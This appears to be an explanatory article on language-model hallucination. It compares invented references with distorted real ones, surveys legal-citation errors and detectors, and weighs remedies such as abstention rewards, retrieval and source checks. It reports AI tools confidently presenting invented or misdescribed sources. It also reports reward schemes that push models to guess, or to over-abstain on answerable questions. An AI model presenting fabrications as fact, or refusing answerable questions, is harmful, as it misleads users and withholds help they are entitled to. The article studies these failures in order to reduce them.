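*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* describes clinical confabulation as statements, caused by brain damage, that conflict with a patient's history and present situation. Under this description, a patient can confabulate without inventing anything. For example, a retired man might tell his doctor that he has to leave for the shipyard, where he last worked thirty years ago. The job was real, and only the time is wrong. Patients often confabulate by misplacing or mixing real memories. A comparable error in a model would be a distortion or a conflation.

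In 1987, the neuropsychiatrist Michael Kopelman distinguished two forms of confabulation. *Provoked* confabulation occurs when patients answer questions or take memory tests, and healthy people make similar errors when they try to recall something after a long delay. *Spontaneous* confabulation occurs without prompting and can be persistent and elaborate. Kopelman linked it to frontal lobe damage in addition to memory loss.

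A chatbot's false answer looks more like provoked than spontaneous confabulation, because it follows a question. But provoked confabulation resembles ordinary forgetfulness, so this similarity gives little reason to use a clinical term. An unrequested false detail in a long answer may resemble spontaneous confabulation, but the chatbot is still responding to a prompt and has no equivalent of an injury that disrupted a previously normal memory.

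The word is popular because it suggests filling a gap without intending to deceive, which fits a model that invents a paper when it has no information about a real one. But in a survey cited in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, about 40% of the researchers preferred "fabrication" as a replacement for "hallucination".

That paper reserves "confabulation" for confident errors that persist under every prompt and setting tested. The label can apply to both a wrong birthday and an invented book, so it does not separate distortion from fabrication. It also does not prove that the model lacks the right answer, because another rewording of the prompt might produce it.

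## Which errors are caught and which do harm

An error does less damage if someone notices it in time, and fabrications and distortions need different checks. A lawyer can find out that a court ruling doesn't exist by searching for its citation in a legal database. If the ruling exists but a chatbot has misdescribed it, the lawyer has to read the ruling and compare it with the description.

Suppose a brief cites 100 cases. Ten do not exist, and another ten are real but do not support what the brief claims. A perfect existence check removes the ten nonexistent cases and passes the other 90, including the ten that are miscited. The error rate falls from 20% to 11%, but all the remaining errors now look verified. A lawyer who then read ten of the 90 at random would have a 29% chance of finding no errors.

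Checking whether something exists also requires a source to search. *New sources of inaccuracy* reports that OpenAI's Whisper, which turns speech into text, put invented content into transcripts of medical conversations. Without the recording, a doctor has nothing to check the transcript against.

### Five kinds of false legal citation

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) divides false citations in court filings into five types. A US citation gives the case's name and its volume and page in a published series of rulings, so a reader can check whether the named case appears on that page.

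| Error | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" | Searching for the case |
| Mismatched name | "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" with the volume and page of *Malcolm v. National Gypsum* | Comparing the name with the volume and page |
| Wrong page | Page 511 instead of 514 | Opening the ruling at that page |
| Misquotation | "Exclusions" where the court wrote "carve-outs" | Searching the ruling for the exact words |
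| Misrepresentation | A real defamation ruling cited for a point it does not make | Reading the ruling |

A nonexistent case is a fabrication, and the last three errors are distortions. A mismatched name is usually a conflation of two real cases, like the NeurIPS reference that combined details of three papers.

To test automatic checkers, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 passages from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021 and inserted errors into half of them. They added 300 summaries that language models had written of rulings, 258 of them false. Five models then checked the citations by searching legal databases in several steps.

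GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that are correct, was 55.0%. If both figures come from the same count, only about 41% of its warnings were correct. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the checker also found several mistakes in the original briefs.

The checker reliably detected nonexistent cases and mismatched names. It found 95.2% of misquotations, 83.2% of misrepresentations and 52.8% of wrong page numbers. Liu and colleagues describe all three types as difficult, although the checker's detection rate for misquotations was well above its overall average. The figure for page numbers is low partly because free legal databases often lack them. The misrepresentations may have been easier to spot than those in real filings, because a model's false summary of a whole ruling can be further from the truth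 than a lawyer's slight overstatement.

### Asking the model the same question again

Some detectors need no outside source, because they test whether a model gives the same answer each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, had models answer each question ten times. Another model grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. In its simplest form, the score is

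semantic entropy = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

where each *p* is the share of answers with a particular meaning. If a model gives ten different dates for someone's birthday, the score is ln 10, or about 2.3. If it gives one date seven times and another three times, the score is 0.61, and if it gives the same date every time, the score is 0.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a randomly chosen wrong answer scored higher than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% or 70% for three other methods. The models were versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral with up to 70 billion parameters. Farquhar and colleagues also used the method to check 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4. They generated questions that each claim would answer, then asked the model those questions.

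The grouping can cause false alarms. A model asked when a television service launched sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software treated these as different answers, although both were correct.

A wrong answer that the model gives every time also scores 0. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for confabulations, their term for wrong answers that vary with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They say it does not help with errors learned from false training data. Simhi and colleagues found confident errors on questions the model could otherwise answer correctly, and the method misses some of these too because their semantic entropy is low.

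The score therefore separates unstable answers from stable ones, whether the error is a fabrication or a distortion. It can catch a distortion such as the wrong target for a cancer drug if the model sometimes gives the right one, but it would miss an invented book whose title the model gives consistently.

### Asking who wrote an invented paper

A model can repeat an invented title exactly, especially if the title is in the question, but give inconsistent details about it. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, used this inconsistency to test references. They borrowed the idea from detectives, who question witnesses separately and ask open questions.

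They asked each of six models for 1,000 titles on topics in computer science and looked for exact matches with the Bing search engine. GPT-4 had invented 46.8% of its titles, and the other models had invented more. The researchers then asked the same model about each title in two ways:

- A *direct* question asked whether the work existed. The score was the share of "yes" answers in ten attempts.
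- An *indirect* question asked who wrote it. The score was the average overlap between the author lists from three separate sessions.

For GPT-4, the indirect questions ranked a real title above an invented one 88% of the time, and the best direct question did so 89% of the time. Indirect questions worked better than direct ones for ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, and combining both methods gave the best results for every model.

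The indirect questions failed on some titles that resembled real ones. GPT-4 invented "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and in all three sessions attributed it to Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. Familiar parts can therefore make an invented reference look consistent, which is a particular problem for chimeras. The test can also reject a real paper if the model knows its title but not its authors.

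Agrawal and colleagues tested only whether titles were real. A reference with a real title and the wrong year would pass, and so would an accurate reference cited for a claim the paper does not make.

### What peer reviewers missed

People can judge quite reliably whether a work exists by looking it up. Agrawal and colleagues gave four computer scientists 100 titles that GPT-4 had generated, along with search links, and each agreed with the automatic labels on at least 99.

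But readers do not always check references. The 100 false references from NeurIPS got past the three to five experts who reviewed each paper. The conference had told reviewers to flag hallucinations, according to a statement by its board that Jessica quotes in *Machine learning research is not serious research*. Ansari also reports that GPTZero found more than 50 hallucinations in papers submitted to another conference, ICLR 2026, and that reviewers had given some of these papers 8 out of 10.

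Ansari argues that reviewers missed the NeurIPS references because each combined several kinds of deception, such as a plausible title with a working link to another paper. But he did not observe or question any reviewers. One reference on the list names its author as "Firstname Lastname", which almost anyone who read it would recognize as fake. A simpler explanation is that many reviewers did not read the reference lists closely.

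The published papers also cannot show how many false references reviewers caught, since authors could have removed those before publication. GPTZero checked whether references matched real works, not whether those works supported the claims made about them. So the fact that reviewers missed some false references doesn't show whether they miss fabrications more often than distortions.

The Moses illusion suggests that readers often miss small changes to true information. But people in those experiments were answering questions, not checking a text for mistakes, so a careful editor might do better.

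Whether an error is noticed can also depend on who reads it. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the journalist Peter Vandermeersch published AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotations in 15 of 53 posts in his newsletter. Another reporter uncovered them by searching for the quotations and asking the people quoted. Those people could tell whether they had made a remark, but an ordinary reader would have had to search for it, and finding nothing would not have proved that nobody said it.

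### Counting errors in court filings

Courts provide the largest public record of false AI output that someone caught. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. He separates fabricated authorities, false quotations and misrepresented authorities. For *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, he lists ten fabrications, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations.

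The database had 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. The party was someone without a lawyer in 885 of the American cases and a lawyer in 587. Some entries record only a warning.

*Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) reports 11 American cases in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in 2026 by 27 July. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the worldwide number fell in the second and third quarters of 2026. Both can be true if cases peaked early in the year. The recent figures may still rise, because Charlotin relies partly on others to send him decisions.

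LawDistrict, a legal documents company, classified 3,609 errors that courts had recorded, according to Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). It classed 53% as citations to nonexistent cases, 26% as misrepresentations of real cases and 20% as false quotations. The last two categories, both distortions, made up nearly half of the errors.

The real share of distortions is probably higher than the database shows. An error is recorded only if an opponent or judge notices it and the court then writes about it. An opponent can show in a sentence that a case does not exist, but has to argue about what a real case means to show that it was misdescribed. Lawyers often overstated rulings before they had chatbots, so a court may treat a misrepresentation as ordinary bad argument and never mention AI.

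Even a modest difference in detection could explain the breakdown. Suppose filings contained equal numbers of nonexistent and misrepresented cases, but courts recorded 20% of the nonexistent ones and 10% of the misrepresented ones. The database would then contain two fabrications for every misrepresentation, almost exactly the ratio LawDistrict found. These rates are hypothetical, and nobody knows the real ones. The public sees only cases in which someone was caught and a court reported it (UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026).

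One fabrication can also lead people to discover other errors. A judge who finds a nonexistent case has good reason to read everything else the lawyer cited, which may be how some misrepresentations get into the database. A filing with only misrepresentations is less likely to prompt that kind of check.

Studies of the models themselves can have the same bias. Liu and colleagues had eight versions of ChatGPT write legal documents from 92 prompts. The share of hallucinated citations fell from about 25% for early versions to 1.23% for a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. But they counted only nonexistent cases and mismatched names, so these rates do not show whether the models got better or worse at describing real cases. Later versions also cited more cases per document, and those cases were less famous, so a judge is less likely to know them without reading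 them.

Legal research tools that search real rulings can still misstate them. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) found that a Westlaw tool had cited a real case about whether a covenant was enforceable, but stated the opposite of what the court held. In another answer, the tool said that a Nebraska court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which a state court cannot do. Checking only that the cited cases exist would miss both errors.

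### Which kind does more harm

People who consider fabrications worse often argue from the purpose of a citation. Jessica compares an invented reference to an invented experimental result, because both present evidence that does not exist. She rejects the NeurIPS board's view that a paper with false references may still be sound, and argues that tolerating them encourages authors to stop checking. In court, a fabrication can also waste time after someone catches it. Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned that invented rulings waste opponents' and courts' time and money, and could damage the reputation of the judges they are attributed to, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

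A reader who commented on Jessica's post argued the opposite. He often finds real papers cited for claims they do not contain, and would rather a bad reference "fail fast" than send him through an irrelevant paper. A distortion can also do more damage if nobody catches it. If a lawyer checks only that a case exists and advises a client based on the reverse of its ruling, the client may give up a good claim.

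Neither argument settles how severe a particular error will be. An invented criminal conviction can ruin a reputation and a wrong drug dose could kill someone, but an invented reference for an uncontroversial point may change nothing, and a wrong page number is a nuisance. How many people see an error depends mostly on where it appears. A false answer in one conversation may have a single reader, but a search engine can show the same claim to many people.

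Fabrications can persist even after someone exposes them. The judge in *Mata* attached one of the invented rulings, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his decision as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main legal databases, then carried its full text, with links to other invented cases. They corrected this within days, and by June 2026 only one other court had cited the ruling, in a case about the dangers of such inventions. Errors in print are harder to correct because copies already sold will keep them. Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth* contained fabricated and misattributed quotations from ChatGPT and Claude, and he is working with his editors to correct future editions, according to OECD's *Nonfiction Book on AI Contains Fabricated Quotes Generated by AI Tools* (2026).

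Correcting a fabrication can also leave a distortion behind. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, lawyers deleted invented rulings from a filing but kept the statements of law the rulings had supposedly supported. The court called this a cover-up. An existence check on the revised filing would not have flagged those statements, because they no longer cited anything.

Whether fabrications or distortions do more harm overall depends partly on how often each is caught. If a document contains ten of each, and its checkers catch 95% of the fabrications but only 40% of the distortions, an average of half a fabrication and six distortions will remain. Each uncaught fabrication would then have to do 12 times as much harm as an uncaught distortion for the totals to be equal. This calculation leaves out the work of finding and removing errors, which may account for most of the harm fabrications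 do in court.

Measuring which errors are caught and which do harm would require following both kinds of error from the model's output to their consequences, including errors that nobody reports. Neither Charlotin's database nor the studies of detectors do this. Court penalties are an imperfect substitute because they depend on how honest the lawyer was afterwards as well as on how much harm the error did. In Adam Feldman's review of 100 recent American cases involving lawyers, nearly every error of high importance to a case led to serious consequences, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *After the Hallucination* (2026). But lawyers who promptly admitted their mistakes faced serious consequences much less often than those who gave misleading explanations or blamed others. In *Mata*, the judge imposed the $5,000 penalty partly because the lawyers defended the invented rulings and submitted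 copies that ChatGPT had also made up.

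## Which remedies work on which errors

A remedy that helps a model recall a stored fact should do little for a fact the model never learned. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Hazel Kim and colleagues tested this by sorting errors into types and measuring how well 14 published methods detected and corrected each type. They used two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with closed-book questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

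When a model got a question wrong, they asked it again using up to 30 paraphrases that added no hints, several different instructions, and five settings for how randomly the software picks tokens. They then gave the error one of three labels:

- A *recoverable* error is one where the model gave the right answer at least once. (Kim and colleagues call this a "semantic illusion".)
- *Expressed uncertainty* means that the model was never right but declined to answer or signalled doubt at least once.
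- A *persistent* error is one where the model was wrong every time and never signalled doubt. (They call this a "confabulation".)

About ten paraphrases were enough to give stable labels. With ten, the shares depended heavily on whether one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know".

| Instructions | Persistent | Recoverable | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 36% | 62% | 2% |
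| One instruction invites "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

The invitation turned most of the persistent errors into expressed uncertainty. However, one doubtful reply is enough for that label, so the 32% does not measure how often a model would express doubt to a user who asked once.

The 14 methods received only the original question. Some compared repeated answers, some used the model's internal state, and three supplied outside knowledge. Seven relied on a measure of the model's uncertainty. With answer-only instructions, these seven missed about a third of both persistent and recoverable errors. They corrected 29.5% of the recoverable errors they detected but only 3.9% of the persistent ones.

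If a model makes 1,000 errors in the proportions shown in the table's first row, the average rates for the seven methods give the following result.

| Label | Errors | Detected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 360 | 237 | 9 |
| Recoverable | 620 | 399 | 118 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 20 | 15 | 0 |

So about 127 errors would be corrected, and nearly all of them would be recoverable. This estimate is approximate because it multiplies averages across methods, and the methods that detect the most errors may not correct the most. Detection rates also varied widely between methods.

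Only the methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of persistent errors, about 20% of those they detected. At that rate, if they detected the same 237 errors, they would correct about 47 instead of 9. They still did better on recoverable errors, perhaps because they often didn't supply the fact the model lacked.

### Whether one right answer proves knowledge

A model that gets a question right once in many attempts may just have been lucky. If it has a 5% chance of guessing correctly each time and the attempts are independent, it has a 40% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts and a 79% chance in 30. On the median recoverable question in the experiment, Gemma answered 17% of the paraphrases correctly and Llama 13%, or about five and four out of 30.

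Kim and colleagues found that the paraphrases did not make the right answer more likely on average. This is evidence against the paraphrases acting as hints, but not against the model reaching right answers by luck. Better evidence against luck is that the rate of relabelling levelled off as they added paraphrases, whereas independent guesses should keep turning persistent errors into recoverable ones.

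Simhi and colleagues required six right answers out of six, a much stricter standard. A model with a 20% chance of guessing correctly would pass on only about one in 16,000 questions. A simple instruction still corrected far more errors made despite knowledge than errors made from ignorance, so luck does not explain the whole difference.

But the stricter test leaves out the questions in between, where many recoverable errors occur. A model that answers a question correctly 15% of the time would be wrong in all six attempts about 38% of the time, and the error would then count as ignorance. "Recoverable" is therefore best understood as a prediction that another attempt might help, not proof that the model knows the answer.

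### Rewarding abstention

If a model can't produce the right answer, it can still avoid giving a wrong one. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The training method compares several responses to the same question:

advantage of a response = (its reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

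Training makes a response more likely when its reward is above the average for the model's responses to the same question, and less likely when it is below. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. If the model gives one wrong answer and abstains once, the average is −0.5, so abstaining becomes more likely. If it gives two correct answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, the average is 0.25, so abstaining becomes less likely. The same reward therefore encourages abstention on questions the model keeps getting wrong and discourages it on questions the model often gets right.

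The usual binary reward scores abstaining as −1, the same as a wrong answer, so training does not favor abstaining over guessing. The benchmark scoring that rewards guessing has a similar effect.

The table shows average results for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of questions, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct, with documents | Wrong, with documents | Abstained, with documents |
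|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0.0 | 41.1 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning with some "I don't know" labels | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 40.1 | 48.8 | 11.1 |
| Two-way reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Three-way reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

Without documents, the three-way reward cut wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5% and correct answers by only 1.1 points. The two-way reward raised correct answers to 36.7%, so choosing the three-way reward instead means 5.7 points fewer correct answers and 42.8 points fewer wrong ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, the three-way reward produced 4.1 points fewer correct answers than the original model and 10 points fewer than the two-way reward.

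A larger penalty for errors should make a model more cautious. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help, which would make answering worthwhile only above 50% confidence, and 100 for medical diagnosis, which would raise the threshold to 99%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for abstaining also controls how much accuracy is traded for fewer hallucinations.

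However, fixed rewards can make a model abstain too much. In *KARL* (2026), the same rewards of 1, 0 and −1 caused abstention to rise sharply early in training while accuracy fell. Most of the groups of responses that influenced abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions, so they pushed the model towards abstaining. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead adjusted the reward for abstaining according to the model's other responses to the same question. They report no loss of accuracy and better abstention than with a fixed reward on only 17 of 31 datasets.

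Abstention suits errors caused by missing knowledge, whether the model would otherwise invent a book or give a wrong date. When the model has learned a fact but still gets it wrong, abstention replaces the wrong answer with no answer, although another prompt might have produced the right one. Steering a model's features for unfamiliar names can also produce refusals, but it has prevented false answers less reliably.

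### Adding training data

Training on more text could fix some errors caused by ignorance by supplying the missing facts. Stating each fact in several different ways could also help a model recall it. This worked for Allen-Zhu and Li's small models, but their experiment does not show how much it would help a large chatbot.

Adding facts after pretraining is riskier. In Wei and colleagues' trial, fine-tuning Llama on correct answers without documents raised its error rate from 53.1% to 75.2% and lowered its accuracy by 7.3 points. The model learned to answer every question, including those it would previously have declined. The training data may not have included the facts needed for the test, so the trial does not show that adding the right facts would fail. But the result is consistent with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that learning new facts can damage a model's answers about old ones.

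Changing the training labels reduced errors, but the model also gave far fewer correct answers. Wei and colleagues had the model answer each training question 256 times. If the model was never right, they replaced the correct answer with "I don't know". Fine-tuning on these labels brought errors down to 33.5%, but correct answers fell from 32.1% to 19.9%. The three-way reward produced fewer errors than this and lost far fewer correct answers.

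### Supplying documents

In *retrieval-augmented generation*, software searches for relevant documents and adds their text to the prompt. The model can then answer from the documents instead of relying on its parameters. Retrieval should help most with facts the model never learned, but it can also help it recall facts it has stored.

In Wei and colleagues' trial, the effect of providing documents depended on the model. Documents raised the original Qwen model's accuracy from 22.7% to 38.6% and cut its errors from 61.4% to 46.5%. Llama's accuracy rose by 5.6 points, but its errors also rose slightly because it abstained less. The documents seem to have led Llama to answer questions even when the documents lacked the necessary information. Combining documents with the three-way reward worked better, giving 44.4% correct answers and 18.8% errors.

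*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on 950 questions about law, research, medicine and programming, and had another model ask follow-up questions. The models had to cite sources for their factual claims, except in the programming tasks, where a judge looked for nonexistent packages and functions. Web search cut the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from about 60% to about 30%. These rates are high partly because a true statement with a bad citation counts as a hallucination.

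### Real sources that do not support the claim

Retrieval may prevent a model from inventing a source without ensuring that the source supports what the model writes. Fan and colleagues therefore checked separately whether each source existed and whether it supported the claim. For example, one answer cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires answers that do not change over time. They found that models with web search still commonly cited real sources that did not support their claims.

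Legal research tools show the same problem. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Varun Magesh and colleagues gave about 200 questions to three commercial tools between March and May 2024. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They called an answer incomplete if the tool declined to answer, gave an irrelevant reply or left out supporting citations.

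| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI but gave far fewer complete answers. It searched only practical guides, not court rulings. About 45% of its complete answers were hallucinated, compared with 21% for Lexis+ AI. Magesh and colleagues found that when Westlaw and Practical Law answered directly, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than those of GPT-4, which had no access to a legal database.

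LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". This could be true in the narrow sense that each link leads to a real document. But when someone asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by another judge. The search had probably matched the judge's first name to the plaintiff's surname. The answer still contains a fabrication, because it presents Wilgarten as a real judge, but a lawyer who checked only whether the case exists would find that it does.

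Other answers distorted what the documents said. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as being in force, and cited the ruling that had struck it down. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' rights to their creations in the game *Second Life*, when the court was only describing what the company had announced.

The study supports the idea that retrieval leaves many errors of this kind, but does not prove that they replace invented sources one for one. Its overall rates combine invented sources, false statements and real sources that do not support a claim. The tools also sometimes invented material despite retrieval, as when Westlaw's tool quoted a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. To measure any replacement, researchers would have to run the same model with and without search and count each kind of error separately. The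 tools have changed since 2024, so the rates may no longer apply.

### Thinking before answering

Thinking lets a model generate related information before it answers, which may help it recall a stored fact. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, thinking helped far more with facts that models had encoded than with facts they had not, so it suits errors made despite knowledge better than errors from ignorance.

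Thinking can also make correct answers less consistent, as it did for the Gemma 3 models, which were not trained to think. Training a model to think may, however, make it less likely to refuse unanswerable questions, because developers often use rewards for correct answers in that training. Fan and colleagues cite research suggesting that such training can have this effect, and the two-way reward in Wei and colleagues' trial reduced abstention almost to zero.

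In their own tests, Fan and colleagues found that effective thinking reduced hallucinations, but more reasoning effort did not always reduce them further. This makes sense if a model soon finds the facts it can recall. More thinking cannot retrieve a fact the model never learned, and it may give the model more chances to come up with a plausible explanation for a guess.

### Checking that a source exists

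Software could look up every book, paper, ruling or code package named in a draft answer before showing the answer to the user. If a lookup failed, the model could remove the item or search for a real one. This targets fabrications directly, whatever their cause. It would catch a chimera if the software checked whether the whole record existed, but not if it only checked that the author and journal were real.

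Fan and colleagues' judge gives the best indication of how well such a check might work, although they used it to score finished answers, not to correct drafts. It searches the web, retrieves full documents and decides whether each source exists and supports the claim. On about 120 claims from research answers, it agreed with human annotators 97.0% of the time about the source and 87.9% about its content. Two annotators needed about ten hours for these claims because they had to understand the papers before they could check the content.

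An existence check misses more real references when its database is less complete. Zhao and colleagues' first search failed to find about 5% of the references in scientific papers, and most of the missing ones were not hallucinations. A chatbot that deleted every reference it could not find would therefore lose several real ones for every hundred it suggested. It would probably lose more among obscure works, which users may find hardest to locate without help. Marking the unfound references as unconfirmed would keep the real ones but leave some invented ones in the answer.

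Filters can also hide errors. Some answers from Westlaw's tool relied on overruled cases without citing them. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software suppressed citations to cases that its database flagged as bad law but left in the statements based on them. A reader would then have the false statement but no source to check.

### Choosing a remedy

Kim and colleagues recommend rewording a question before adding outside knowledge, since rewording takes little effort and may show that retrieval is unnecessary. Of 91 papers on hallucination they reviewed, about 14 concluded that models needed outside knowledge, but about ten of these had not tested whether rewording would fix the errors.

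A chatbot also needs a signal of which answers are likely to be wrong and which remedy to use on each. Kim and colleagues found that comparing repeated answers was most useful for correcting recoverable errors, while signals from the model's internal state were better than other uncertainty measures at detecting persistent ones. Simhi and colleagues could sometimes predict from the model's internal state, before it began to answer, that it would get a fact wrong despite having learned it. A system with such a signal could try thinking first, search if the answer remained doubtful, and abstain if the search found nothing.

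The following table matches errors to the remedies that seem most promising.

| Error | Likely cause | Remedy | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact that the model gets right under other prompts | Failed recall or a misleading prompt | Thinking or rewording the question | Strong for short factual questions, though some recoveries may be lucky guesses |
| Wrong fact that the model never learned | Fact missing or rare in training text | Retrieval, with abstention if it fails | Strong for abstention in small models; mixed for retrieval alone |
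| Description of a nonexistent thing named in the question | Unfamiliar name and a habit of answering | Abstention or search | Moderate, since some models already reject most invented names, but few tests measure the cost for obscure real ones |
| Invented reference or chimera | Missing details and familiar parts | Checking the whole record before output | Moderate, because checkers identify false sources well but their tests mostly use finished text |
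| Real source that does not support the claim | Misread document or poor search result | Comparing the claim with the full source | Moderate, with less reliable automatic checks than for existence |
| Conflation of people with the same name | Ambiguous name, confused recall or mixed search results | A more specific question and separate documents for each person | Weak, since few trials separate the causes |
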